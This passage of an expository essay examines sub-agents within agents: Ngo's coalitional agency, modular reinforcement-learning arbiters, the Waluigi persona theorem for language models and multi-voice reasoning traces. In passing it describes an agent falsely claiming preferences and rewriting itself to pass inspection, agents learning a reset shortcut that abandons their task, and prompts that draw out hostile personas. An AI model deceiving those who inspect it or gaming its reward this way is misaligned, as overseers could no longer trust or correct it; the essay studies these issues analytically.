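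Ngo likes this auction because a rational sub-agent won't bid more than the reward it expects. One commenter replied that it might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. More simply, a sub-agent can gain by underbidding. If it expects a reward of 0.8 and the next highest bid is 0.6, it can bid 0.61 and expect a profit of 0.19, whereas an honest bid of 0.8 would leave it with nothing. The conditions allow this because they forbid only overestimates. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this auction for its simplicity and say that one where the winner pays the second-highest bid would work as well. In a single auction of that kind, an honest bid is the best strategy.

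Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also learn to defect, so the theory doesn't predict what a particular pair will do.

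### Ngo's proposal

In 2025 Ngo proposed putting markets, auctions and votes inside an active inference agent. He starts from a hierarchy in which higher levels predict what happens at lower ones, and treats any fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a sub-agent. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller the sub-agents, which range from ones perhaps concerned with a single object to ones as large as an ideology. When their predictions conflict, the usual approach is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This rewards sub-agents for exaggerating their confidence, so Ngo would replace the average with three procedures.

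| Subject of disagreement | Procedure | Reason to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | Prediction market | Traders who are wrong lose money |
| What to do | Auction | The winner pays its bid and gets only the actual reward |
| What to aim for | Random ballot, after bargaining | Voting for anything else can't improve the draw |

Goals need a vote because no later event shows which goal was correct. The ballots produce a probability distribution over outcomes, which can serve as the agent's preference distribution. The agent judges a plan by how far its distribution of outcomes diverges from this one. If half the votes are for the mountains and half for the sea, a plan that always leads to the sea has a divergence of 0.69, while a plan equally likely to lead to either has a divergence of zero. Without bargaining, the preference distribution is a linear pool, which can't benefit every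 member by Lee and colleagues' measure. The sub-agents can therefore all benefit by that measure only if they make deals before they vote.

Ngo calls such composites coalitional agents, and he also considers how expected-utility maximisers could form one. They can't foresee every decision or be sure of each other's honesty, which was his objection to weighted sums in the cake example, so he suggests that they should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They might give each member its own area of responsibility, take turns at random, vote between pairs of options or let one member choose who decides. He conjectures that ideal bargaining of this kind would often lead to something like his modified active inference agent, with the market's prices as its beliefs and the results of the vote as its goals.

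Mathematicians have proved results about the individual parts, including Gibbard's theorems on voting, the existence of logical inductors and the guarantees of the auction. Nobody has proved the convergence, and Ngo himself calls the work vague and tentative. His main evidence is Critch's result that parties with different beliefs should bet their influence on who is right, which resembles a prediction market. But the result concerns only beliefs, and it assumes the parties already know each other's beliefs, so it doesn't explain why they would choose a procedure that rewards honesty.

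The vote, the auction and the market may also lose their guarantees when the same sub-agents take part in more than one of them. A sub-agent that badly wants a certain plan might accept a small loss in the market to make the plan look promising. In the auction's theory, the reward comes from outside, but here it depends on a vote in which the bidders take part. A sub-agent could therefore vote for the goals that its own plans serve best, to collect larger rewards.

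An earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, sets out three assumptions behind the approach. The first is that goals act as sub-agents that understand their situation and protect themselves. The second is that one of the agent's goals is to make its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others. The third is that outside incentives affect the goals' bargaining positions without determining what the agent does. According to the post, the first assumption becomes less plausible for simpler sub-agents, and an AI system may have little control over how training changes its goals.

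It also raises the question of why the bargains would be kept when no outsider can enforce them. Its tentative answer is that someone who breaks promises made by her past self can hardly expect her future self to keep the promises she makes now. This may give an agent that expects to depend on its later selves a reason to keep its bargains, but it gives little reason to a sub-agent that is about to lose all its influence.

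### Objections

Several readers of Ngo's proposal thought that capable agents would not need such procedures, because they could merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum. One reader described how two AI systems could make the merger trustworthy by watching a new system being built and then handing over their resources to it. Neither could then misrepresent the code the new system ran.

Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function. Inspecting a neural network that nobody can interpret wouldn't reveal what it wants. He added that agents could change themselves before the inspection. For example, an agent could falsely claim that it becomes furious if it gets too little cake, then rewrite itself to make the claim true. It would then pass an honest inspection and have a stronger bargaining position. The reader suggested basing the merger on what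 each system originally wanted, as shown by records of its training. Ngo doubted that agents could reliably work out what others as intelligent as themselves had originally wanted.

The reader also expected AI systems to develop ways to reveal their internals to each other, since those that could would get better deals. Whether merging is realistic therefore depends mostly on how well agents can read each other's goals. Ngo concedes that companies nearly have one explicit goal, profit for their shareholders, and that this makes them easier to merge. It also means that agents might simplify their goals to join powerful coalitions, and he hopes that coalitional agency can offer them an alternative.

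A different objection is that a theory of individual agents already covers coalitions. An agent can decide to listen to certain other agents, commit to using their answers before knowing them, and so behave as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts. But a company's personnel policy affects everyone in it and can start political battles that are hard to understand one contract at a time. This is a good reason to study coalitions, but it doesn't show that every individual agent is a coalition, which was the reader's main concern.

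Agents may not work the same way at every scale. One commenter noted that the parts of an animal live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them, while animals in a group also compete with each other. Small human communities, where everyone knows each other, work differently from large ones that need a bureaucracy. Developers usually train AI systems as single agents, which may also favour the scale of the single agent. Another commenter expected that an agent's planning horizon would depend on how quickly competition could destroy it.

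Ngo bases his case for a scale-free theory on the similarities he sees between minds, firms and countries. Those similarities are a reason to look for common mathematics, but they don't refute the objection about evolution. That objection is compatible with a theory in which the same procedures operate at every level but the amount of conflict differs.

The most detailed critic argued that many capable agents, such as a simple chess program that searches ahead and scores positions, have no sub-agents at all. Ngo agrees that the division into sub-agents has to stop somewhere. At the bottom, he would accept simple utility maximisers, such as one that picks up a cup within the next second and assigns 1 to success, 0 to failure and −10 to knocking the cup over. He also accepts that an agent able to calculate every consequence would not need a coalition. An agent that can't do this, he thinks,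 needs parts that can object to a plan even if they don't share the concepts behind it. When one part invents a clever scheme, another should be able to warn that schemes of this sort usually fail.

The critic also doubted that coalitions last. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms that depend on each other so completely that the colony looks and behaves like one animal. Members of a close coalition may likewise turn into parts of a machine with a single purpose, or they may choose a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is far from Pareto-optimal. In the voting example, it would give each sub-agent an expected 0.5, while a compromise would give both 0.8. He accepted that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes fall to dictators, but claimed that dictatorships tend to lose out to countries without dictators. A commenter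 answered that this advantage might disappear once AI can do most of the work that rulers now need people for.

Ngo's reply rules out a leader who pursues only its own goals, but not one who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which can be Pareto-optimal. He objects to that arrangement on grounds of trust, because the leader has no reason to keep counting the others' utilities once it has power.

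## Sub-agents in machine learning systems

Someone who builds a composite agent in software can write the leader's code, which avoids Ngo's worry about an untrustworthy leader. Researchers in reinforcement learning have done this for more than twenty years. Each part of these systems pursues its own reward, unlike the actor and critic described earlier.

### Modules and an arbiter

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents from modules that learn separately. For each possible action, a module reports a Q-value, which is its estimate of the total reward if the agent takes that action now and then carries on, usually with later rewards counting for less. An arbiter adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Each module is a full sub-agent because it has preferences (its reward function) and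 expectations, and could run the whole agent by itself.

The sum can lead to bad choices if the modules use Q-learning, a standard method in which a learner assumes that it will make all later choices itself. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which a robot stands between two doors. One module gets 10 if the robot goes through the left door, another gets 8 if it goes through the right door, and either choice ends the task. A reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later.

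| Action | First module | Second module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

Each module calculates values as if its preferred action will be taken on the next step, so it rates waiting almost as highly as taking that action now. The robot therefore stays where it is at every step and never earns any reward. With two equally valuable goals, this happens whenever the discount factor (here 0.9) is above 0.5.

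Sarsa, another standard method, avoids the mistake because each module learns from what the whole agent actually does next. If the robot always stayed, the modules would learn that staying is worth nothing, and the robot would go left. Staying for one step before going left is then worth 9 to the first module and 0 to the second, a total of 9, which is less than the 10 from going left at once. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent learns the best behaviour with Sarsa modules but not with Q-learning modules.

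Laroche and colleagues also prove that if every module sees the full situation and learns from the arbiter's best action, the modules' updates add up to those of a single Q-learner that receives the sum of their rewards. The composite is then an ordinary agent whose goal is Harsanyi's sum. Modules are most useful when each can ignore part of the situation, but then the learning may not converge. In a simplified version of the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, Q-learning modules became very unstable when the game included some noise. Modules that learned from the arbiter's choices scored about as well without noise and were much less affected by it.

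Sarsa has its own drawback when priorities change. While the agent pursues one goal, the modules for other goals learn the low values that this behavior gives them, so their Q-values are wrong when their goals take priority. Q-learning modules keep values that are right for their own goals, but adding them can mislead the agent. In an example from *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025), an agent that wants two kinds of juice can go left, which is really worth 3.5, or right, which is worth 4.5. The Q-learning modules' values combine to 5 for both, so the agent goes left half the time.

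Their remedy adds the KL penalty from decision free energy, so each module values a situation by the decision free energy of the available actions instead of by the best action. The modules' values can then be combined exactly, but only if the combined reward is a soft maximum of the modules' rewards. With equal weights and a β of 1, rewards of 4 and 0 combine to ln(0.5e⁴ + 0.5e⁰), or 3.3, while rewards of 3 and 3 combine to 3. An average would favour the second pair. The soft maximum can therefore favour serving one module very well over serving both fairly well, which may not be what the designer wants. The researchers also tried an ordinary weighted sum of rewards with the penalty, and it too did better than adding Q-learning values.

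### Modules with incomparable rewards

Adding Q-values also requires the modules to use comparable scales. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a programmer who writes a module that finds food for a simulated rabbit and borrows another that avoids wolves. If the borrowed module's rewards are much larger than the food module's, the rabbit will avoid wolves but hardly eat.

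Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that this problem has no general solution. They wanted an arbiter with five properties.

- It can handle any set of modules.
- If every module prefers an action, the arbiter chooses it.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's Q-values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- No module always gets its way.

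They concluded that no arbiter can have all five properties when there are three or more actions. They treated the modules as voters and applied Arrow's theorem. If we can stretch and shift each module's values freely, then values of 3 and 5 for two actions are equivalent to 0 and 100, so the arbiter can use only their order.

Stretching alone isn't enough to reach that conclusion. If all Q-values were positive, the arbiter could avoid the problem of units by multiplying them, as Nash's bargaining solution does with gains, and still have the other properties. Multiplication fails as a general solution because Q-values can be negative, for example when they include a penalty for meeting a wolf. The zero point is also often arbitrary. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to a module's reward at every step doesn't change its preferences.

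Simpkins and Isbell built the "benevolent dictator" that Bhat and colleagues had proposed, an arbiter with its own reward function that learns which module to put in charge in each situation. They tested it on a small grid with one rabbit, one wolf and one piece of food. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added Q-values settled at a lower score, while the arbiter did as well as before.

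The comparison somewhat favours the new arbiter, because its reward was the same as the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents. The designer also has to decide how to weigh food against safety when writing that reward, so the problem of choosing weights remains. An arbiter that puts one module in charge can also miss compromises. In the evening example, it would give the whole evening to one desire and never split it.

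### One learner or four

Even when a designer could write a single reward, separate modules may learn better. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated animal with four needs. The resource for each need is concentrated in a different corner of a grid. The animal sees only the squares around it and its four internal levels. These levels start at 0.5 and fall steadily, and the animal's goal is to raise them to about 5 and keep them there. It has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

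One version of the animal used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four shortfalls. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need, and added their Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network did better when it started with a longer period of random movement, up to 10,000 steps. The four modules needed almost no random movement to match or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module steers the animal somewhere, the others get to explore that place too. When hunger dominates, for example, the animal goes to the food, and the module for water learns what is in that corner.

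Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20. The modular animal kept its other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. The two versions also had different reward formulas, which weakens this result as evidence for modules. A module's drive was the square of its level's distance from its target, while the single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. With one level stuck 15 above its target, correcting an error of 1 in another level still earned the responsible module a reward of 1, but earned the single network only √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. A single network rewarded with the sum of the modules' rewards would have been a fairer comparison. This objection applies less to the result about exploration, because all four levels started equally far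 from their targets.

The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a variety of environments and that modular agents performed well as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to exploration and to more efficient representations, since each module can focus on what matters for its own need.

Mahajan and Seymour later pointed out that these modules use Q-learning, so their summed values can be wrong. In their own maze, where the valuable goal changed every 1,000 episodes, Q-learning modules still did their best only with a schedule for reducing random choices. Modules with the KL penalty didn't need one, and they earned the most reward of the methods compared. However, *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) reports that modular learners performed as well as before when researchers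 replaced a reward that aligned each robot with its swarm by a purely self-interested one. A standard learner did much worse, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

Rewards based on needs can also lead an agent to neglect its task if it has an easier way to meet those needs. This couldn't happen in Dulberg and colleagues' grid, where the animal could meet its needs only by finding resources. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could also reset their needs with an easy action. They learned to use it and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned them more reward. These agents were single learners, but a module rewarded for one need would have the same reason to vote for the reset.

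### Personas in a language model

Developers don't divide a language model into modules with separate rewards, so any sub-agents have to emerge in training. The forum post *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that they could emerge if a system learns to imitate people, whose preferences often conflict, while training also strongly favours parts that optimise. Lee and colleagues instead start from the model's output. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If we write these scores as a weighted sum of several sets of scores, the model's distribution is a logarithmic pool of the corresponding distributions, which we can call personas.

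They use this to analyse the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Users have reported that a model trained to be helpful can become easier to prompt into the opposite behaviour, for instance through role-play. In the theorem, Luigi is a benevolent persona whose weight rises while the whole model stays nearly the same.

1. Each persona has a profile vᵢ(o), which is ln Pᵢ(o) minus its average over the whole model's outputs. It is positive for outputs that the persona especially favours.
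2. If the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the logarithm of the whole's probability for output o changes by about Σ Δβᵢvᵢ(o).
3. If the whole doesn't change, this sum is zero for every output. Multiply it by Luigi's profile and average over the whole's outputs, and the result is still zero.
4. Luigi's own term is positive, so the other terms must add up to something negative. Either personas opposed to Luigi gain weight, or personas aligned with it lose weight.

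A persona counts as opposed to Luigi if the average product of their profiles is negative. Suppose a model can give a friendly, plain or hostile answer. Luigi gives these answers scores of 4, 0 and −4, Waluigi gives them −4, 0 and 4, and an indifferent persona gives all three 0.

| Change | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Indifferent weight | Friendly | Plain | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
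| Before training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 87% | 12% | 1.6% |
| The whole stays fixed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Only the indifferent persona loses weight | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 91% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Only Waluigi loses weight | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |

The second row, where the whole stays fixed, is the only one in which Waluigi has to gain. The theorem follows almost entirely from this assumption, since if one contribution to a constant total rises, something must offset it. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. But developers train a model to change it, and they can use whatever change the penalty allows to make it friendlier. Under the theorem, the opposed personas must gain weight only if the whole changes by less than Luigi's gain would cause by itself and the aligned personas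 don't lose enough weight to make up the difference.

The paper also states a special case, in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no aligned persona loses weight, and concludes that Waluigi must gain weight. But these conditions can't all hold. The definition counts neutral personas as aligned, so only Waluigi can lose weight. Since the weights always sum to one, Waluigi must lose weight if Luigi gains any, and the whole then changes by more than the theorem allows. The special case works if neutral personas can lose weight, as they do in the table.

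A greater weight for Waluigi also doesn't make the model more hostile by itself, since the first two rows give the same answers. It would matter if a prompt could switch off Luigi. If the other two personas kept their relative weights, the chance of a hostile answer would then be 67% in the first row and 93% in the second. This assumes that the personas are real parts of the model that a prompt can switch off. We can't determine this from the model's ordinary answers, because both sets of weights describe them equally well. Lee and colleagues' caveat that components need not match real circuits or personas applies here too, and they call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" only heuristic names.

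Suppose developers want to make some set of bad outputs less likely but can change the model only by a fixed small amount. Lee and colleagues also prove that, to a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of these outputs more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Intuitively, developers who can push against Waluigi directly have an extra direction in which to move the model. This is a reason to try the method, but the proof assumes that developers can reliably suppress Waluigi, which would be the hard part with a real model.

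### Debates inside reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined whether such passages contain several voices, using DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models released in early 2025. The researchers classified the text and inspected features inside the models related to personality and expertise. They found a much wider range of perspectives, and more conflict between them, than in models without reasoning training.

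They also ran training experiments. Base models rewarded only for correct answers began to write more conversationally. Models that had first learned from examples written as conversations then improved much faster than models that had learned from monologues. This comparison is more informative than the first result because the experimenters chose the format themselves. A follow-up essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), says that the conversational structure causes the models' advantage on hard problems. It cites experiments in which prompting for conversation and amplifying it improved accuracy. Such experiments are good evidence that conversation helps, but it may not account for the whole advantage.

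The voices are not necessarily sub-agents. *DialogueReason* (2025), which trains models to reason in dialogue, uses "agent" in Minsky's sense and attributes a model's habit of writing "Wait..." to a reflection agent. Like Minsky's Find and Grasp, a habit of stopping to check has no beliefs or preferences. The perspectives in a society of thought are better candidates, since they have recognisable expertise and defend different views. But we can also predict what two arguing characters in a novel will say from what each believes and wants, without supposing that the novelist's brain contains two agents.

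The perspectives were also trained together on a single reward for the right answer, whereas each of Dulberg and colleagues' modules had its own reward. The perspectives may therefore differ on how to solve a problem without having different goals, much like the specialists in Gottwald and Braun's call centre.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test. Researchers could change the training so that a cautious perspective's objections led to worse answers, then see whether that perspective changed its behaviour while pursuing the same goal. If the model simply wrote fewer objections, we could explain this as one learner dropping a habit that training no longer rewarded. The case for a sub-agent would be stronger if the perspective found another way to make answers cautious across many problems. Conversational text and internal features associated with personality don't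 distinguish between these possibilities.
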